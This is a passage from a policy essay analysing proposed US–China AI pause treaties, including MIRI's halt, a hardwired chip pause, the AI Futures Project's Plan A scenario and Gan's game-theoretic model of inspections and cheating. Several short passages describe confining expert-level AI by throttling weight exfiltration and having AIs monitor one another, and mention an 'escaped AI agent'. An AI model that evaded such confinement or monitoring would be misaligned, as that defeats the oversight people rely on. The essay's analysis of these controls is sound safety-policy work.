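The strength of this objection depends on what inspectors have to watch. Monitoring large data centres resembles nuclear inspection and would hardly affect most people. Reading everyone's conversations with AI systems, or registering home computers, would be much more oppressive. If training methods keep improving, a treaty that lasts for decades will push governments towards the more oppressive measures. The hardwired pause could avoid some of this if the new chips really are useless for training.

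### When the pause would end

MIRI's proposed halt would last until people could develop superintelligence without catastrophic risks. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 public statement that sets a similar condition of broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Neither the proposal nor the statement specifies how much agreement among scientists would be enough. The United States and China would presumably both have to approve any relaxation, so either could prolong the halt. Whichever country expected to be behind when training resumed might prefer to do so.

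The proposed hardwired pause would last about ten years. A fixed period is much easier to check, but it is not necessarily connected to safety, because the ten years might pass without anyone learning to control stronger models. Krueger himself calls for an indefinite moratorium.

Restarting could also be dangerous. If training methods had improved threefold a year in the meantime, the first run on 100,000 chips would be equivalent to a run on nearly 6 billion chips today. MIRI's limits on research would make that jump smaller. Without those limits, even if governments restarted gradually by letting factories make only a few thousand training-capable chips at first, those chips would be enough to train models far beyond today's.

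## A verified pause between the United States and China

Neither the MIRI treaty nor the hardwired pause could work without both the United States and China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes year by year how the two countries might agree to a pause and what they would gain from it.

In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They let AI improve at a controlled pace until 2035, pause development when it reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announced the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that he and his colleagues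 are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid the risks of AI if they want the growth.

### What people would get, and when

Much of the economic gain would come before the halt. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models in monitored data centres, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. AI would soon be able to do most white-collar jobs, and the government would pay every American a "citizen's dividend" tied to the growth of computing power. The dividend would start at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035.

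*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes an economy that is doubling about every year by the mid-2030s, when only 8% of Americans have paid work. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of roughly 70% a year.

People would keep using expert-level AI during the halt. Millions or even billions of copies would work on curing diseases and making later systems safe. Alexander calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy", and nobody has shown that expert-level AI would make economies grow that fast.

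Plan A also draws the line between acceptable and hazardous AI much higher than MIRI would. A model at the level of top experts could presumably hack better than Astra and do most of the work of building its own successor. The plan relies on keeping such models confined. Their data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did. Alexander thinks this confinement would work for expert-level AI, but not for superintelligence.

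The AIs that the public uses are supposed to be bad at AI research. That would be hard to arrange, since so much AI research is ordinary programming. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job. This would be worth a great deal to businesses, but it would also let a model pick up dangerous abilities after its safety tests, so the two governments ban it.

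### Checking compliance and deciding to restart

The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors could enter. Companies would also have to make their research transparent. Alexander reports that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, and that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

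If the United States hid 1.5% of its estimated 2026 chip production, it would have about 103,000 B300-equivalents, and Fithian thinks that training Astra took more than 100,000 chips. China makes far fewer chips, so hiding the same percentage would give it much less. The plan tries to limit what a secret project could do by getting most improvements from more computing power instead of new algorithms, which are much easier to hide.

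Alexander does not want the pause to last too long, for several reasons. Arms control agreements often collapse, and he points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make a secret AI project easier, and other dangers, such as nuclear war, would continue during the pause.

The restart has two steps. First, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, meaning that they reliably have the goals people intend them to have, governments would give them final control over a few things such as nuclear weapons. Elected leaders and the Chinese government would still make ordinary policy. Second, the AIs would advise on when superintelligence was safe to build. In the scenario, they go ahead in 2040, soon after gaining these powers, but Alexander would let them wait until 2100 if they thought it necessary.

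This end condition depends on a result instead of a date, which is an improvement on a fixed ten-year pause. However, somebody has to decide whether the AIs are aligned, and much of the evidence would come from the AIs' own research. Either government might also declare its own AIs ready and the other's unready. The scenario has no court or voting rule for such disputes. In it, countries would ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". In the continual learning case, the American president and Xi Jinping shout at each other over the phone until Xi agrees to a ban.

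### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

Gan tests whether an agreement like Plan A could last if each government would cheat whenever it stood to gain. He first considers how long a country that has fallen behind would need to catch up.

The follower gains ground through its own research and by copying the leader. Suppose it is 100 units behind and advances 16.7 units a month, 13.3 from copying and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed, it would cover the gap in six months. If the leader halts, however, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. With half the gap closed, copying adds only about 6.6 units a month, for a total of 10. Near the end, the total is little more than 3.4. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

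The formula for this simple case is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d,

where d is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month (0.133 here) and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts (3.9 here). In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, copying closes 10.6% of the gap a month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

Gan inferred how much China copies rather than measuring it. He took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates and calculated how much copying would make both true. If the lead were four months, copying would have to provide 94% of the follower's progress, and if it were eight months, 58%. The model shows how a short lead could allow a longer pause, but it doesn't confirm that the United States could pause that long without China catching up.

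If the leader paused alone for those 12 months and did safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe in the model would fall from 80% to 29%. A one-year pause by both countries would be hardly better, at 27%, but they could continue it. The chance would then fall to 7% after two years and 2.3% after three.

These low numbers depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing expert-level AI can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until that country finishes too, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race.

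### When cheating pays

Gan then has each government choose between pausing and secretly advancing. The table shows what one country gets, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| Country advances | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

Each number is what a country could win, multiplied by its chance of avoiding a catastrophe in which it loses everything, minus its costs. Gan values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

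Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Inspections change this if they expose a breakout while the other country can still respond. The other country then resumes development, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the response window is w months long, the cheater escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). A government has no reason to cheat if

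2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)),

which simplifies to

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w.

With a window of 12 months, inspectors need to average 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. That gives them only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. In the model this is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater who is caught loses so much.

However, governments will accept only limited monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and Gan assumes that each unit of m reduces each country's payoff by 27, so neither would accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Even with that much monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. A government that calculated as Gan assumes would still comply, but one that was reckless or misjudged its chances might attempt a breakout.

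The agreement can hold only if the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than the countries will pay. This requires a response window of at least 0.383 ÷ (1.5/27), or 6.9 months.

### The response window shrinks

Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while development is paused. The later a government starts cheating, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to catch up. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though its visible lead in capability stays the same.

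| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation fails after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. By month 24, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspectors, because a race is worth 1.0.

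In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, if monitoring cost half as much, a window of about 3.4 months would be enough, and cooperation would last at least until month 31.8. After that, a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, so his analysis stops applying. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to start. Cooperation would last only until month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breakout.

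The agreement could also require both countries to do equal amounts of safety research. Gan estimates that this would make cooperation safer, and therefore more valuable, and would extend it to month 25.5.

Growth in computing power shortens the window, but it would also pay for the benefits in Plan A, because the citizen's dividend rises with it. Inference-only chips, as in the hardwired pause, would largely remove this conflict once the old chips were gone.

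### How much of this is assumption

Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is just as arbitrary. The model can show which changes would lengthen or shorten an agreement, but its figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that the follower would have 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, no matter how long the pause had lasted.

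In the model, being overtaken also counts as a strategic disaster. But if a follower cheated from the first day while the leader paused for the full 36 months, the follower would pull ahead only for a while, because it would have nobody left to copy and fewer chips than its rival. The leader would resume on schedule and still reach expert-level AI first. A breakout would therefore settle the outcome only if the follower could act decisively while it was ahead.

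Greater danger can weaken the agreement. The agreement relies on the threat that if one side cheats, the other will start racing too. That threat is believable when racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. With the much higher risks from Gan's own simulations, where a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the victim of cheating would rather keep waiting, and the potential cheater knows this. Safety research would eventually lower the risk of a race enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation would then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

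### Equal rivals

Plan A would probably make the two countries more alike, because they would raise the capability ceiling at the same time and see each other's research. Alexander thinks China would agree partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

In Gan's model, though, an agreement between equals is harder to sustain. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't need to copy it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than either country would pay for. Halving the cost would let the agreement start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

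If the two countries were also equal in capability, any secret progress would immediately put the cheater ahead. The other country's time to respond would then depend on how big a lead must be before it is decisive.

| Lead needed for a decisive advantage, in months of full-speed progress | How long cooperation lasts |
|---|---|
| 6 | It never starts |
| 9 | 5.7 months |
| 12 | 12.4 months |
| 18 | 22.8 months |

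If computing power kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold over the 60 months of Plan A's pause. If a 12-month lead were decisive, the response window between equally matched states would be about 17 days at the start of the last month, and monitoring would have to cost roughly a twelfth of what Gan assumes. Five years of practice and help from expert-level AI might make it that cheap, but governments would have to sign the agreement before they knew whether it would.

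Gan's example also halts development earlier than Plan A does. His halt comes when AI can replace a company's programmers but can't yet match top experts. In his model, research at the expert level goes ten times as fast with the same computing power, so Plan A's later halt might leave even less time to respond.

### A harsher threat

Plan A has a stronger penalty than a return to racing. Each country could destroy the other's computing power, but would have to expect the same in return. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

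It is meant to solve a problem that Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes. If the agreement broke down after years of growth in computing power, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. This adds little risk for someone who already thinks AI is 99% likely to cause extinction, but for someone who puts the risk at 10% and doesn't expect explosive AI progress on its own, a failed Plan A could be far worse than no plan.

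The harsher penalty might help. If it were added to Gan's example and left a caught cheater with 0 instead of 1.0, a response window of 4.4 months would be enough, instead of 6.9. But if the country that carried out the threat also ended up with 0, it would do better to wait and get 0.6. The threat would therefore be hard to believe unless a country could destroy its rival's chips and keep enough of its own.

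### What inspectors might give away

Gan counts only the money and staff that monitoring takes. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections also carry a security risk. Each side must reveal enough to show that it is complying, but revealing that much can also show a rival how to attack. They find that this problem undermined arms control between the world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

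Inspections that make it harder to cheat on an AI pause could also create serious security risks. Inspectors who know where all of a country's chips are would know which sites to bomb, which would make a surprise attack easier. If they can see how a data centre protects its models, they may learn how to steal them. Inspections may also expose military work, since some of the chips may be used for it.

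If each country considered this exposure as bad as losing 0.5 on Gan's scale, whether or not anybody cheated, the gain from cooperation would fall from 1.5 to 1.0, and the countries would fund less monitoring. The agreement would then need a response window of 10.3 months, so it would last less than six months. If they considered the exposure worse than a loss of about 0.64, the agreement would never start. Checks that reveal only whether a chip is training a forbidden model could therefore be worth much more than the money they save on inspectors.

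### Promising not to use an advantage

China might fear American AI even if the United States obeyed every rule, because the United States might gain the ability to destroy the Chinese state. In the worst case, this fear could lead China to attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if its AI made that easy.

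They describe two main difficulties. The first is that AI could change the balance of power so much that today's penalties stop mattering. A government that planned to dominate its rivals could keep its promise for years, then break it once it had the decisive technology. Economic penalties might not deter it, because a sum that looks enormous today could seem trivial after rapid AI growth. This is the most extreme form of Fearon's argument about rising states.

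The other difficulty is that intentions change. China might believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or expect that anyone who acquires so much power will want to use it.

The United States could make public promises that would damage its reputation if it broke them. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. A promise would be stronger if the United States gave up the means of breaking it. Patell and Guest discuss hardware that would prevent AIs from having certain capabilities, and changes to war powers and to the written instructions that govern models' behavior. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist.

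They conclude that the United States would struggle to make a convincing promise if everyone knew it was about to gain a decisive advantage. It would be easier in more realistic conditions, where China may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it aggressively. American reassurance would then only need to persuade China that an attack wasn't worth the risk, and to last until China caught up.

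Promises by companies would not be enough. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments might believe AI companies have close ties to Washington even if they don't. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

Credible restraint by both countries would also help a pause last, because control over the future would be worth less to each country. If that control were worth 3 on Gan's scale instead of 4, cooperation would be worth 2.05, a breakout 2.4 and a race 0.7. A response window of 4.6 months would then be long enough, and the agreement would last more than two years with the same inspectors. But each country would have to believe the other's promise of restraint before it could safely accept less monitoring.

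### Paying for restraint

The United States could also offer China money or access to AI services in exchange for cooperation. Under Plan A, other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, use of the models and a share of the wealth AI produces. Alexander calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, since no country besides the United States and China could do much with AI by itself. Sharing these benefits with China could matter more.

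Suppose the leader paid the follower 0.2 on Gan's scale, but only if both had complied. The follower would get 2.7 from cooperation and be less tempted by the 3.2 from a breakout. The leader would get 2.3, so it would pay for somewhat less monitoring. On balance, cooperation would last until about month 26 instead of month 18.9. If the payment exceeded about 0.24, the leader would gain so little from cooperation that it would be tempted to cheat.

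What the United States offers China matters as much as how much it offers. Sharing chips that can train models would turn China from a weak follower into an equal rival and leave the United States less time to respond if China broke the pause. Canada made a similar mistake when it gave India a reactor that could produce plutonium. It would be safer to share medicines, income and the use of models that stay in monitored data centres. The United States could provide these month by month and stop if China cheated.

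China, conversely, would worry about coming to depend on services the United States could cut off for unrelated reasons. The payments would deter cheating only while they were worth more than the potential gains from a breakout.

### The talks so far

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in September 2026. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Reuters. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, The Express Tribune reported.

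An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it falls far short of Plan A because it doesn't require either country to declare its chips, admit inspectors or stop any training. A few days after the summit, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The two governments could still use the dialogue for small exchanges of the kind Schelling recommended, such as reporting incidents promptly.

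### The case that no deal is possible

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments would be reluctant to sign something like Plan A because it specifies how they could destroy each other's data centres but not how they would settle disagreements. Most agreements narrow what the parties can fight about, but under Plan A two presidents would bargain over each new training method while each could wreck the other's economy.

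The United States or China might use the power to destroy AI chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's did, it might gain from a strike that destroyed both countries' chips. China might also worry about an unstable American president. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

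One of the scenario's creators replied that the group had considered a more structured agreement and would welcome a better design. He thinks open research and mutual deterrence would still improve on the present situation, even if governments had to improvise their way through each dispute. That may be true once an agreement exists, but it doesn't explain why either government would accept the exposure.

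Another objection is about privacy, because governments in the scenario could technically read most of what people ask AI systems. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run under a firm guarantee that nobody stores the conversations, while up to 100 billion could run without one, a ratio of one to a million. The creator replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of the computing power were private. The critic doubts that two governments with this power would keep the privacy rules when nobody could force them to.

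China may also see no need for an agreement. It is perhaps eight months behind in AI, but it leads in batteries, robots, electricity production and many other industries. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether such a confident country would accept one of the most intrusive treaties in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect.

The scenario's creator answered that whichever country is falling behind will want a deal more, so the United States will become more interested if China catches up. This is plausible, but the United States has the least reason to sign while its lead is large, which is when it has the most time to respond to cheating. If China closes the gap, the United States may be eager for an agreement but no longer have enough time to respond to cheating, which would make the agreement unenforceable.
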